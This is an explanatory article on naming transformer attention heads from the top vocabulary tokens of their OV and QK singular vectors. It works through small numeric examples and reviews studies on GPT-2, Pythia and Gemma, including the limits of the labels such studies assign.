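# Interpreting attention heads from the top tokens of their singular vectors

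## Attention heads, their weight matrices and the singular value decomposition

Reading the top tokens of singular vectors is a method for naming an attention head, one of the small components of a language model. An analyst takes a matrix of learned weights from the head, splits it into simpler terms with a standard linear algebra method called the singular value decomposition (SVD), and lists the words in the model's vocabulary that score highest on each term. If the lists are full of countries and cities, the analyst calls the head a "geography head". The method takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text. For the same reason, the name is a guess about the head's behaviour made without observing that behaviour, and each of the several steps behind the guess can fail.

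The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Most of its vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That paper, from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote the arithmetic of the transformer, the standard design for language models, in a form that is slower to run but easier to reason about.

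### Tokens, the residual stream and the unembedding

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers in this field often study, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, mostly English words and pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which in GPT-2 medium is a list of 1,024 numbers. The model then keeps one vector of that length for every position in the text. Each of its 24 layers computes updates from these vectors and adds them to the vectors.

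Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its own weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. Because layers only add, the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. The components that write to the stream are attention heads and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP processes each position separately, so only heads move information between positions.

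After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual-stream vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the residual-stream vector, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding up the products. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the score as this dot product. The dot product is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix, transposed, for both embedding and unembedding, but not every model does.

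### Where a head attends and what it writes

For each position in the text (the destination), a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one (the sources). It takes a transformed copy of the vector at each source, multiplies the copy by the weight, and adds the total to the residual stream at the destination. Working code does this with four narrow matrices per head: query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues point out that these four act only in pairs, so that one can multiply each pair together and describe the head with two square matrices:

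attention score of destination i for source j = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

what the head writes at destination i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j. The weight Aᵢⱼ comes from the scores in the first line, after a fixed rescaling and a softmax that makes the weights for each destination add up to 1. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it writes when it attends there.

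A thought experiment in the same paper shows how cleanly the two can be separated. It runs a model once to record every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. If the model consists only of attention layers, the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and each head is reduced to its OV matrix and a set of fixed attention weights.

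Because of this separation, once the attention weight is set, the head's output depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they frequently found errors of this kind in one-layer models. For naming heads, the separation means that even a perfect description of the OV matrix would not show when the head uses it.

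These formulas omit biases and layer normalisation. One can fold biases, the constants that a layer adds, into the weights. One can also fold in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, except that it divides each vector by a number that varies from position to position. Once the rest is folded in, the x in the second formula is a rescaled copy of the residual stream with the same direction.

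### The OV matrix as a sum of terms

An OV matrix is too large to read directly. In GPT-2 medium it has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, more than a million, and a single entry means nothing because the model's design doesn't tie the coordinates of the residual stream to particular properties. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same model. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table with a meaningful entry for every pair of tokens, but that table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues hoped that the right matrix decomposition would condense such tables, but said they did not yet have a clear answer about which decomposition to use.

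The SVD is one candidate. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of terms, each with one strength, one output direction and one input direction:

W_OV = s₁ w₁ r₁ᵀ + s₂ w₂ r₂ᵀ + … + sₖ wₖ rₖᵀ

The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ > 0 are the singular values. The vectors r₁, r₂, … are the read directions: each has length 1, and each stands at right angles to all the others. The write directions w₁, w₂, … have the same two properties among themselves. A column vector times a row vector, such as w₁r₁ᵀ, is a full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but a very simple one, since whatever goes in, the output lies along w₁. Applying the sum to an input x gives

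W_OV x = s₁ (r₁·x) w₁ + s₂ (r₂·x) w₂ + … + sₖ (rₖ·x) wₖ

so that the amount the head writes along each write direction is the singular value times the dot product of the input with the matching read direction, all multiplied by the attention weight. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses the same formula to study heads that specialise in particular topics. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each term to a neuron, which also has an input direction to detect something and an output direction to report it. The comparison breaks down at the threshold. A neuron of the usual kind suppresses inputs below a cut-off, whereas a term of the SVD passes everything on in proportion, and when the dot product is negative it subtracts the write direction.

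The number of terms, k, is the rank of the matrix, which is small for an attention head. In GPT-2 medium, the value matrix reduces the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream to 64, and the output matrix expands those 64 back to 1,024. The output matrix can't recover what the value matrix discards, so a head has at most 64 terms. The combined matrix maps any part of the input at right angles to its read directions to zero, and these parts span at least 960 of the 1,024 dimensions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives the same count for GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head again has 64 non-zero singular values. This limit is a large part of the method's appeal, because a person can look through 64 lists of words.

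The SVD is one of several ways to write the matrix as a sum of simple terms. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) pairs each column of the value matrix with the corresponding row of the output matrix, which gives 64 terms with no further computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trains a decomposition that may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and selects the terms by their effect on the model's output. The SVD is distinguished by the Eckart–Young theorem, which says that if one keeps only its first few terms, no other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The theorem doesn't account for which inputs the head receives in actual text, and a term with a large singular value does little if those inputs seldom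 line up with its read direction.

### From directions to tokens

A write direction is a list of 1,024 numbers. To turn it into words, the method uses the idea behind the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020 (a logit is a token's score before the softmax). The logit lens takes the residual stream from the middle of GPT-2 and applies the final unembedding to it, skipping the remaining layers. In the largest GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the last ones gave the model's final prediction. For instance, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at some layers was "oreceptor", and the model later converged on the correct "oregressive".

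This is not guaranteed to work. The post notes that a network could compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, in which case the lens would return gibberish. According to the post, GPT-2 is different because each layer adds to the existing vector, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. The post also warns that the intermediate vectors probably hold information that token scores do not show.

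Dar and colleagues extended the idea from the vectors that pass through a model to the model's weights. If a vector in the residual stream has token scores, then so does any weight vector that a component adds to the stream, and one can compute those scores without running the model. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, partly because its last step is a plain matrix multiplication. Models such as BERT put a small non-linear network before that step, so the derivation doesn't hold exactly for them.

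A token's score for a write direction w is the dot product of w with the token's unembedding vector. The highest-scoring tokens form the top-token list, from which an analyst picks a label. For a read direction, it is more natural to use the embedding vectors, because the aim is to find which inputs would activate the term. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. In layers after the first, a head's input is no longer just a token embedding, so the list for a read direction is a less reliable guide than the list for a write direction.

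### A small example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions instead of 1,024, and a head with two terms:

- s₁ = 4, with read direction r₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and write direction w₁ = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- s₂ = 1, with read direction r₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and write direction w₂ = (0, 1, 0)

Adding 4w₁r₁ᵀ and 1w₂r₂ᵀ gives an OV matrix with rows (1.92, 2.56, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (1.44, 1.92, 0). The last column is all zeros because the third component of both read directions is zero, so the third component of the input doesn't affect the output.

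Suppose the head puts all its attention on one position, where the vector is x = (2, 1, 5). The dot product of x with r₁ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and with r₂ it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The head therefore writes 4 × 2 = 8 units of w₁ and 1 × 1 = 1 unit of w₂, which add up to (6.4, 1, 4.8). Multiplying x by the full matrix gives the same answer. If the attention weight were one half, the output would be half as large.

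The model in this example has a vocabulary of five tokens. The table lists each token's unembedding vector, its scores on the two write directions, and its score on the vector the head wrote.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score on w₁ | Score on w₂ | Score on the output for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (2, −1, 1) | 2.2 | −1 | 16.6 |
| flame | (1, −2, 1) | 1.4 | −2 | 9.2 |
| the | (1, 0, −1) | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
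| river | (−1, 2, 1) | −0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| ice | (−2, 1, 0) | −1.6 | 1 | −11.8 |

The top-token list of the first write direction starts with "fire" and "flame", so an analyst would probably label the direction "fire". The label works well for this input, because the fire words have the highest scores in the last column, which is eight times the first set of scores plus the second.

If the input is x = (4, −3, 5) instead, the dot product with r₁ is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and the dot product with r₂ is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The head then writes nothing along its strongest direction and five units along the weaker one, so "river" gets 10 and "fire" gets −5. If x = (−2, −1, 5), the first dot product is −2, so the head writes w₁ with a minus sign and "ice" becomes the top token. (The SVD has a related ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both r₁ and w₁ leaves the matrix unchanged.) *From Weights to Concepts*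 (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the SVD to heads in the image model CLIP, makes the general point in a footnote that a write direction's contribution also depends on how well the input matches the read direction and on the attention scores.

### Left, right, read and write

In the SVD M = USVᵀ, the columns of U are called the left singular vectors and the columns of V the right singular vectors. Which set gives the read directions depends on notation. If vectors are columns and the matrix multiplies them from the left, as in Elhage and colleagues and in the formulas above, the left singular vectors are the write directions and the right ones are the read directions. If vectors are rows and stand to the left of the matrix, the roles are swapped. Gentile and colleagues use rows, and state that the head reads along the left singular vectors and writes along the right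 ones. Merullo and colleagues use the conventional name "OV matrix", but they explain in a footnote that their software library multiplies in the other order, so their write directions are also right singular vectors.

The name of the matrix does not reliably indicate the order of multiplication. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses row vectors, so it defines W_OV as the value matrix times the output matrix. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) is harder to interpret. It decomposes W_O W_V as USV and projects the rows of V onto the vocabulary to see which tokens a head encodes. With column vectors, those rows are the read directions. If the paper's code stores its matrices for use with row vectors, they are the write directions. The formula alone does not show which is the case. The terms "read direction" and "write direction" avoid this ambiguity,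 but applying them to a paper that says only "left" or "right" requires checking the order of multiplication.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) decomposes the attention score, so its singular vectors are those of the QK matrix. Both vectors in each pair are read directions, one for the destination position and one for the source, and the score is large when the two positions match the same pair. Findings about these vectors concern where a head attends, so applying them to the write directions of the OV matrix requires a separate argument.

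## How a head is named from its top tokens

Dar and colleagues named heads from their weights without using the SVD. For each head, they computed a table with an entry for every pair of input and output tokens, then kept the 50 pairs with the largest entries. If ("Chennai", "Mumbai") ranks near the top, attending to "Chennai" should raise the score of "Mumbai" by an unusually large amount. That pair comes from head 6 in layer 16 of GPT-2 medium, which mostly pairs Indian cities and states, with a few exceptions such as England and Scotland. Head 1 in layer 18 pairs words for women with names such as Marie and Anne. Other heads have less to do with meaning. One in layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with its last token, as in "G" and "vernment", and one in layer 20 completes set phrases, as in "on" and "behalf".

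GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and Dar and colleagues chose by hand which ones to print. They filtered some lists to remove pairs in which a token maps to itself, and others to keep only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews. The lists therefore show that some heads can be read this way, but not how many.

A single list of pairs also doesn't separate a head's different functions. For head 4 in layer 19, nearly all 50 pairs join a British spelling such as "realise" or "colour" to the word "Whilst", which leaves almost no room for anything else the head might do. The SVD avoids this by first splitting the matrix into terms, each with its own list.

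### The procedure

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI company Conjecture, proposed reading the singular vectors in 2022. They had looked at individual MLP neurons with the method of Dar and colleagues and found that most neurons seemed to mix unrelated topics. They expected better results from the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly. For an attention head, their procedure has six steps:

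1. Multiply the head's value and output matrices to get the OV matrix.
2. Compute the SVD and order the terms from the largest singular value to the smallest.
3. Take the write direction of each term and compute its dot product with every token's vector in the embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is also the unembedding.
4. Keep the k tokens with the highest scores.
5. Read each list and look for something that most of its tokens have in common. If there is such a theme, it becomes the label of that direction.
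6. Put the lists side by side and look for a broader theme that runs through them. If there is one, it becomes the label of the head.

Steps 1 to 4 are arithmetic, so two people using the same settings will get the same lists, but steps 5 and 6 require judgement.

Step 3 involves an unstated choice of which set of singular vectors to use. Millidge and Black's general rule is to use the set whose vectors have the same length as the residual stream. That works for an MLP matrix, which has 1,024 numbers on one side and 4,096 on the other, but not for an OV matrix, where the vectors in both sets have 1,024 numbers. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, reports that Millidge and Black used only the right singular vectors, which are the write directions in Molina's notation, where vectors are rows.

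### The heads in layer 22

Most of the heads that Millidge and Black discuss are in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, near the end of the model's 24 layers. They show each head as a table in which each column lists the top tokens for one singular vector, starting with the strongest vector.

Head 10 is their first example. Its strongest vector gives very common words, which they say happens often and don't consider meaningful. The second vector is about writing, the third and fourth about recordings and ways of recording, the fifth and sixth about journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. They describe the whole head as related to reading, writing, literate culture and social media. They consider it typical for a head to have a broad concept and for each of its vectors to represent a separate aspect of that concept. They found the same pattern in head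 15, which concerns organisations and groups, and in head 5 of layer 19, which concerns law and has vectors for topics such as lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriages.

Head 8's lists contain countries, cities and other places, but one of its vectors is clearly about computer operating systems. Millidge and Black still associated the head with geography, and the procedure doesn't specify how many exceptions would rule out that label.

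Head 3 has no overall theme, but its vectors can be read individually, with separate lists for frost and cold, water and rain, killing and the undead, and dogs and other animals. The head can therefore be interpreted through step 5 but not named in step 6. In one of its vectors, fire words have the highest scores and ice words the most negative. Millidge and Black suggest that it may be convenient to store opposites this way because both are seldom needed at once in a text. They also suspected that the residual stream might contain such opposed pairs, but had not tested this.

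Head 2 is their example of a head that is mostly hard to interpret. A few of its vectors pick out punctuation patterns, but many of the others showed no recognizable pattern.

### What the 70 to 80% figure counts

Millidge and Black claim that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors are highly interpretable in the later layers. Both of their counts covered only MLP matrices, so this figure does not describe attention heads such as those in the tables for heads 10 and 8.

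They made the first count by hand, checking 40 directions from the MLP input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The 960 directions took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. The headline result, the share of directions accepted, is the same range. For the second count, they had the language model GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. About 70 to 80% of these directions passed, and the share often rose from 40 or 50% in early layers to 80 or 90% in late ones.

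Neither count went as far as 50 directions or included any heads, probably because of the amount of work. Millidge and Black estimated that labelling 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would mean judging 19,200 lists, which would take about 100 hours. They give examples from around half a dozen of the 384 heads, nearly all in one late layer, and provide a public notebook where readers can look up the others.

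The MLP figure may not hold for heads. The first 50 terms are the strongest 5% of an MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium, which has up to 1,024, but they are more than three quarters of a head's 64. Millidge and Black's impression, which they stress they had not measured, was that the lists for heads often start to deteriorate after about 30 vectors, while those for MLPs stay readable for longer. They also thought that heads were more specialised than MLPs, with the vectors of one head tending to belong together. If both impressions are right, a head would have fewer readable vectors than the headline figure suggests but would be easier to sum up in a phrase.

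The singular vectors of the QK matrix were much harder for them to interpret. They suggest this is because where a head attends depends largely on syntax and position. For example, a head that attends to whichever token followed an earlier copy of the current one does so regardless of what the tokens are, so its singular vectors would look meaningless as lists of words.

### Reading both directions

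A write direction shows what a head adds to the residual stream, but not which input prompts it. Molina therefore reads both directions in each pair of singular vectors, and treats the OV matrix as a kind of look-up table with read directions as keys and write directions as values. A good label should then make sense as a rule that leads from the read direction's top tokens to the write direction's.

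Molina tried this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0. The results depended heavily on depth. Layer 0 had no readable heads. Layer 5 had one, head 10, with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, Molina could label every head except 5, 7 and 9. This fits the impression of Millidge and Black, who worked backward through the layers of GPT-2 medium and found most singular vectors unreadable by about layer 5.

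The table gives Molina's nine labels for layer 11, with the top three tokens for the sixth-strongest term of each head. Using the same position for every head avoids picking the terms that best fit the labels.

| Head | Label | Top tokens, read direction | Top tokens, write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Formatting and punctuation | abl, isc, Ah | etheless, olson, llah |
| 1 | Gender words | Marie, Sue, Patricia | Woman, woman, woman |
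| 2 | Proper nouns (places) | Gw, otle, Rangers | í, Jinn, Texans |
| 3 | Jobs and industries | sail, boat, sailing | sail, sailing, autical |
| 4 | Letters and numbers | uku, handle, eenth | nineteen, seventeen, seventy |
| 6 | Suffixes and prefixes | xual, ss, soup | Orient, owship, toile |
| 8 | Punctuation | closing quotation marks, "They" | closing quotation marks |
| 10 | First and last names | ==, Sinn, imitation | Stafford, Bradford, Halo |
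| 11 | Identity (output resembles input) | smoke, blowing, sky | smoke, clouds, airflow |

The second list helps most in heads 3 and 11. In head 3, "Dairy, farm" leads to "USDA, Dairy, cows", and "instrument, musical, guitar" leads to "Billboard, halftime, Grammy", so the two sides support the same label. In head 11, the write directions alone would suggest a loose set of physical things and actions, such as air, burning, smoke, light and breaking. Molina calls this head an identity function because each write list resembles its paired read list, which a reader can see only by comparing the two.

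For other heads, the read direction adds little. The top tokens of head 4's write directions are plainly letters and numbers, such as "M, M, m" and "H, H, h", but those of the matching read directions are mostly fragments like "irk, struct, actly". The label describes the head's output, and what activates it remains unclear.

The label "places" for head 2 has weak support. Molina prints 20 terms for each head, and only four of the 20 write-direction lists for head 2 have at least two tokens, out of three, that plainly name a place. Several of the others are surnames, such as "Malfoy, Swanson, Romney". Head 7, which Molina counts as unreadable, has six lists out of 20 in which at least two tokens are pronouns or possessives, such as "ourselves, ours, our" and "my, myself, me". By that count, "pronouns" would have been a better-supported label for head 7 than "places" is for head 2. Longer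 lists might reverse that ranking. But step 6 has no rule for how much of a head a theme must cover, and another analyst could easily have chosen different names.

Even so, the theme of places also appears without the SVD. Dar and colleagues list a head 2 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small under geography, and if they number layers and heads from 0 as Molina does, it is the same head. Their pairs include "Halifax" with "Scotia" and "Tamil" with "Nadu", but also "Finnish" with "onen" and "Icelandic" with "sson", which are surname endings. The head may be supplying words and word endings that go with a place or nationality, which would explain the surnames in Molina's lists. Both papers examined the same weights, so their agreement shows only that two methods find the same theme, and it adds no evidence of what the head does when the model runs.

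Molina compared the labels with a more direct calculation, which applied each head's OV matrix to the embeddings of common nouns, added the result to the original embedding, and listed the top tokens. Molina reports that the results in layer 11 were consistent with the labels, and for several heads they were. Head 2 turned "world" into "Scotland", and head 8 turned everything into commas and common words. Head 10 is labeled first and last names, but it returned "time" for "time", "life" for "life" and "world" for "world", so the comparison doesn't support its label. Nor does this result show that the head copies its input, because the calculation adds the input word back in before reading off the tokens, and a head that contributes very little would give the same result.

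Molina also decomposed the QK matrices and got somewhat clearer results than Millidge and Black. In the last layer, the destination-side singular vectors had themes that matched the OV labels, with punctuation for head 0 and gender for head 1. The source-side vectors had no clear pattern.

### The choices an analyst makes

The three pieces of work described so far differ in nearly every setting. The table sets them side by side.

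| Choice | Dar and colleagues | Millidge and Black | Molina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Input and output tokens, in pairs | Write directions | Read and write directions |
| Token vectors | Embedding matrix on both sides | Embedding matrix | Embeddings normalised for the layer (read), plain embeddings (write) |
| Tokens kept (k) | 50 pairs per head | 15 in the example lists for GPT-3 | 3 per direction |
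| Sign | Does not arise | Both ends, for some vectors | The end that best matches a single token |
| Number of vectors | None (whole matrix at once) | 40 by hand and 30 by GPT-3, in MLPs only | 20 per head |

The choice of side matters most, because a theme on the write side supports a different claim from a theme on the read side. A head that writes place names and a head that responds to them can both end up labeled "geography head", so the label should specify the side.

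The choice of token vectors is easy to overlook in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In a model with separate matrices, using one of them for both directions could produce different lists. On the read side, rewriting a vector exactly in terms of tokens requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, and dot products with the token vectors are only an approximation. Dar and colleagues chose the approximation because an analyst looks only at the top of the list. They tested how well each method recovers the dot product of two random vectors when only the 1,000 strongest tokens are kept. The approximation scored 0.83 on their measure of similarity, and the exact method (the pseudo-inverse) scored 0.10. The approximation tended to lose its advantage when the lists became long.

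Millidge and Black got the opposite result with a search tool they built on the same idea. The tool turns a few words, such as words about fire, into a vector and looks for singular vectors that point in a similar direction. The pseudo-inverse worked significantly better for this search. The search converts words into a vector rather than a vector into words, so the two results can both hold, but they mean that no single matrix is right for every purpose.

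Before reading off a head's top tokens, researchers must decide whether to apply the model's final layer normalisation. Dar and colleagues left it out, arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction, and reported that this worked well in practice. But as Molina points out, GPT-2 also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned bias, which can change the direction. These steps also change which tokens are favoured. When Molina ranked the vocabulary by the length of each token's vector, scraps of website text such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" ranked highest, and "in", "on" and "at" ranked lowest. With the final scale and bias included, the top five were "the", the comma, "and", "a" and "in". A dot product grows with the length of the token's vector, so leaving out the final step favours rare tokens.

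In Molina's lists, the strongest write direction for 11 of the 12 heads in layer 11 gives strings such as "DragonMagazine" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". Molina's rule for choosing the sign may explain this. Millidge and Black found that the first singular vector almost always has the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Molina keeps the end with the largest dot product with any single token, and since rare tokens have the longest vectors, this rule would tend to select the rare end. Another rule could have given "the, and, of" for the same vectors, and an analyst would then have labeled the same matrix differently.

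For later vectors, both ends are often readable. Millidge and Black say the two ends usually concern different aspects of the same broad concept. Reading only one end therefore discards half the evidence, and reading both doubles the number of lists in which a theme might turn up.

A short list of top tokens can look coherent just because it repeats one word. One of the three-token lists in Molina's table of gender words is "Woman, woman, woman" (GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space). A list of fifteen leaves more room for exceptions, and the analyst has to decide how many to accept. Reading more vectors gives a fuller account of the head but adds weaker terms, which are usually harder to interpret.

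### Recent uses

Researchers still decompose attention weights with the SVD, but fewer seem to want to name each head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes decomposing weight matrices as an active line of work. Its examples include papers that use singular directions to trace how heads pass information to one another, or to separate several functions within one component. For relating singular vectors to tokens, it cites only early work on the method, by Millidge and Black, and by Dar and colleagues. Later examples include *Tracing Facts or just Copies*.

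Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, applied part of the method to a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. They read write directions through the unembedding, after an approximate version of the model's final normalisation, but gave them no verbal labels and said that they do not claim "human-readable concept names". They also split the output matrix for all the heads in a layer into blocks of columns (512 wide by default) and applied the SVD to each block, rather than working head by head.

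Manvi and Tajreen's results depended on how they divided the matrix. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and measured how much of a layer's attention output lay along each write direction, compared with a random direction. In layer 12, the directions from the blocks captured an average of 0.20 of the output's squared length beyond what random directions did. The same number of directions from the SVD of the whole matrix captured 0.09. Analyzing single heads is also a choice about how to group the weights, and a different grouping would produce different singular vectors and top-token lists.

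They then checked the token scores against the model's behaviour. They added a write direction to the residual stream while the model was running, recorded how each token's score changed, and compared the ranking of those changes with the ranking that the unembedding predicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the token list gives the effect exactly, and 0 that it gives no information. For the attention output matrices, the average correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.53 in the first six layers, was between 0.33 and 0.49 in layers 18 to 24, and reached about 0.75 in the last layer. All of the layers passed the test, but the threshold was only 0.05 and didn't apply to the first six layers, so the correlations are more informative than the passes. A list of top tokens comes closest to describing a write direction's effect in the last layer, where the fewest later computations can alter what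 a head writes.

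## Whether a singular vector is a unit the head computes with

Giving each singular vector its own label assumes that the vector is a unit of the head's computation, meaning that it matches one feature. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents a property the model uses, such as "this word names a city". The SVD doesn't guarantee this match, since it can decompose any matrix, even one of random numbers. A label on a singular vector describes the head only if training has shaped the weights so that the singular vectors are also directions the model uses.

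In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Gabriel Franco, Carson Loughridge and Mark Crovella make the most detailed case that training aligns singular vectors with features. They note that it is surprising for a singular vector to align with any feature at all. They also find it surprising that several features could each align with one, because singular vectors are orthogonal, so those features must be nearly orthogonal too.

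### A model whose features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues trained a small model in which they could observe the features directly. Each token is a vector of 10 numbers, formed by adding the directions of whichever of the 20 features are present, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. The model learns these directions as it is trained to reconstruct the strengths from the token. Because there are twice as many features as dimensions, the features have to share space, which researchers call superposition, and overlap between them makes the reconstruction worse. Without an attention head, the features settled into 10 pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

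The researchers then added one attention head and trained its QK matrix to give a high score when feature 0 was present at the destination and feature 1 at the source. After training, the matrix had a single large singular value, whose destination-side singular vector pointed along feature 0 and whose source-side singular vector pointed along feature 1. The other 18 features had also shifted into the eight dimensions at right angles to features 0 and 1.

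The same thing happened with more pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. In a smaller run with four pairs, the alignment came one pair at a time, starting with the pair that had the highest target score. The first singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second moved until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly turned toward a right angle with the first feature. Franco and colleagues think this happens because the head's training objective pulls singular vectors toward features while the reconstruction objective pushes features apart. Alignment still occurred when the number of features varied from 10 to 30 and when the head was reduced from 10 dimensions to 4. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of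 tokens, which left too few examples of each pair to learn from.

### When features overlap

Franco and colleagues also proved a result about a head that should respond to a single pair of features, x₁ at the destination and y₁ at the source. Put all the features that can occur at the destination into a matrix X, one per column, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ, which they call the feature covariance. Define Σ_Y in the same way for the source. Their Theorem 1 is that the trained QK matrix has exactly one term, with singular vectors

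u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁

where ∝ means "is a multiple of". If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and u₁ points exactly along x₁. Otherwise the inverse covariance tilts it.

An example with two features in two dimensions shows the size of the tilt. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. The covariance has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the inverse by x₁ gives (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1. The singular vector therefore has a cosine of only 0.8 with x₁, the feature it is meant to represent.

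The tilted vector detects the first feature better than x₁ itself does. Its dot product with x₂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it responds to the first feature but not the second, whereas a detector along x₁ would respond to both. But a good detector can give a misleading top-token list. A token at (1, 0), exactly along x₁, scores 0.8, while a token at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.96 because it also points away from x₂, even though its cosine with x₁ is only 0.6.

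Multiplying the singular vector by the covariance undoes the tilt. In the example, it turns (1, −0.75) back into (1, 0). Franco and colleagues found that this correction significantly improved alignment in their toy model. In a real model, an analyst would first have to estimate the covariance, and therefore the features that the singular vectors were supposed to reveal.

A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment only when a measure of how unevenly the real features are spread is below 0.5. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2 small using the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express a model's internal vectors as combinations of many candidate features. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't cover GPT-2 small.

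They tested this range by experiment instead. They froze the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction until the unevenness was close to GPT-2's maximum, and retrained the head. The average cosine between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is good evidence that features and singular vectors can stay aligned, although at a cosine of 0.75 only 56% of a singular vector's squared length lies along the feature. The test was also fairly mild, because the features that mattered to the head started out at right angles and were stretched in only one direction.

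### Tests on trained models

In GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The SVD splits an attention score into one contribution per term:

score = Σₖ sₖ (uₖ·xᵢ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

If singular vectors match features, and only a few of the features the head responds to are present, a few terms should make up most of the score. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, they decomposed the score for the chosen source minus the average score for the other sources.

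The Pythia-160M test used a prompt in which Simon decides to give a basketball to someone and the model should continue with "Andrew". It covered 12 heads that earlier research had linked to this task. By the end of training, one to four of a head's 64 terms were typically enough to reach the full relative score. The number was also small in most cases for GPT-2 small, tested on 128 prompts of the same kind. The two models encode position differently, so the result is less likely to depend on one way of encoding position.

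A few very large singular values could produce the same sparsity without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated Pythia's singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. This result is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that the particular directions matter.

The count of one to four terms probably makes the scores look simpler than they are. Terms can be negative, and the count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If four terms contribute 5, −2, −2 and 1, the total is 2. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is one, even though the other three together cancel more than half of the first. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on absolute sizes, which avoids this problem. Sparsity also increased during training by that measure, though some heads remained much less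 sparse than others.

Alignment predicts sparsity, so finding sparsity supports the premise but doesn't establish it. A singular vector that mixed two features could also dominate the score on a prompt where only one of them was present. Franco and colleagues did not examine features in real models directly, and they note that some singular vectors may line up with directions that are merely overrepresented among the features. They cite other work, including studies that trace circuits with singular vectors, as evidence that the directions are meaningful and affect behaviour.

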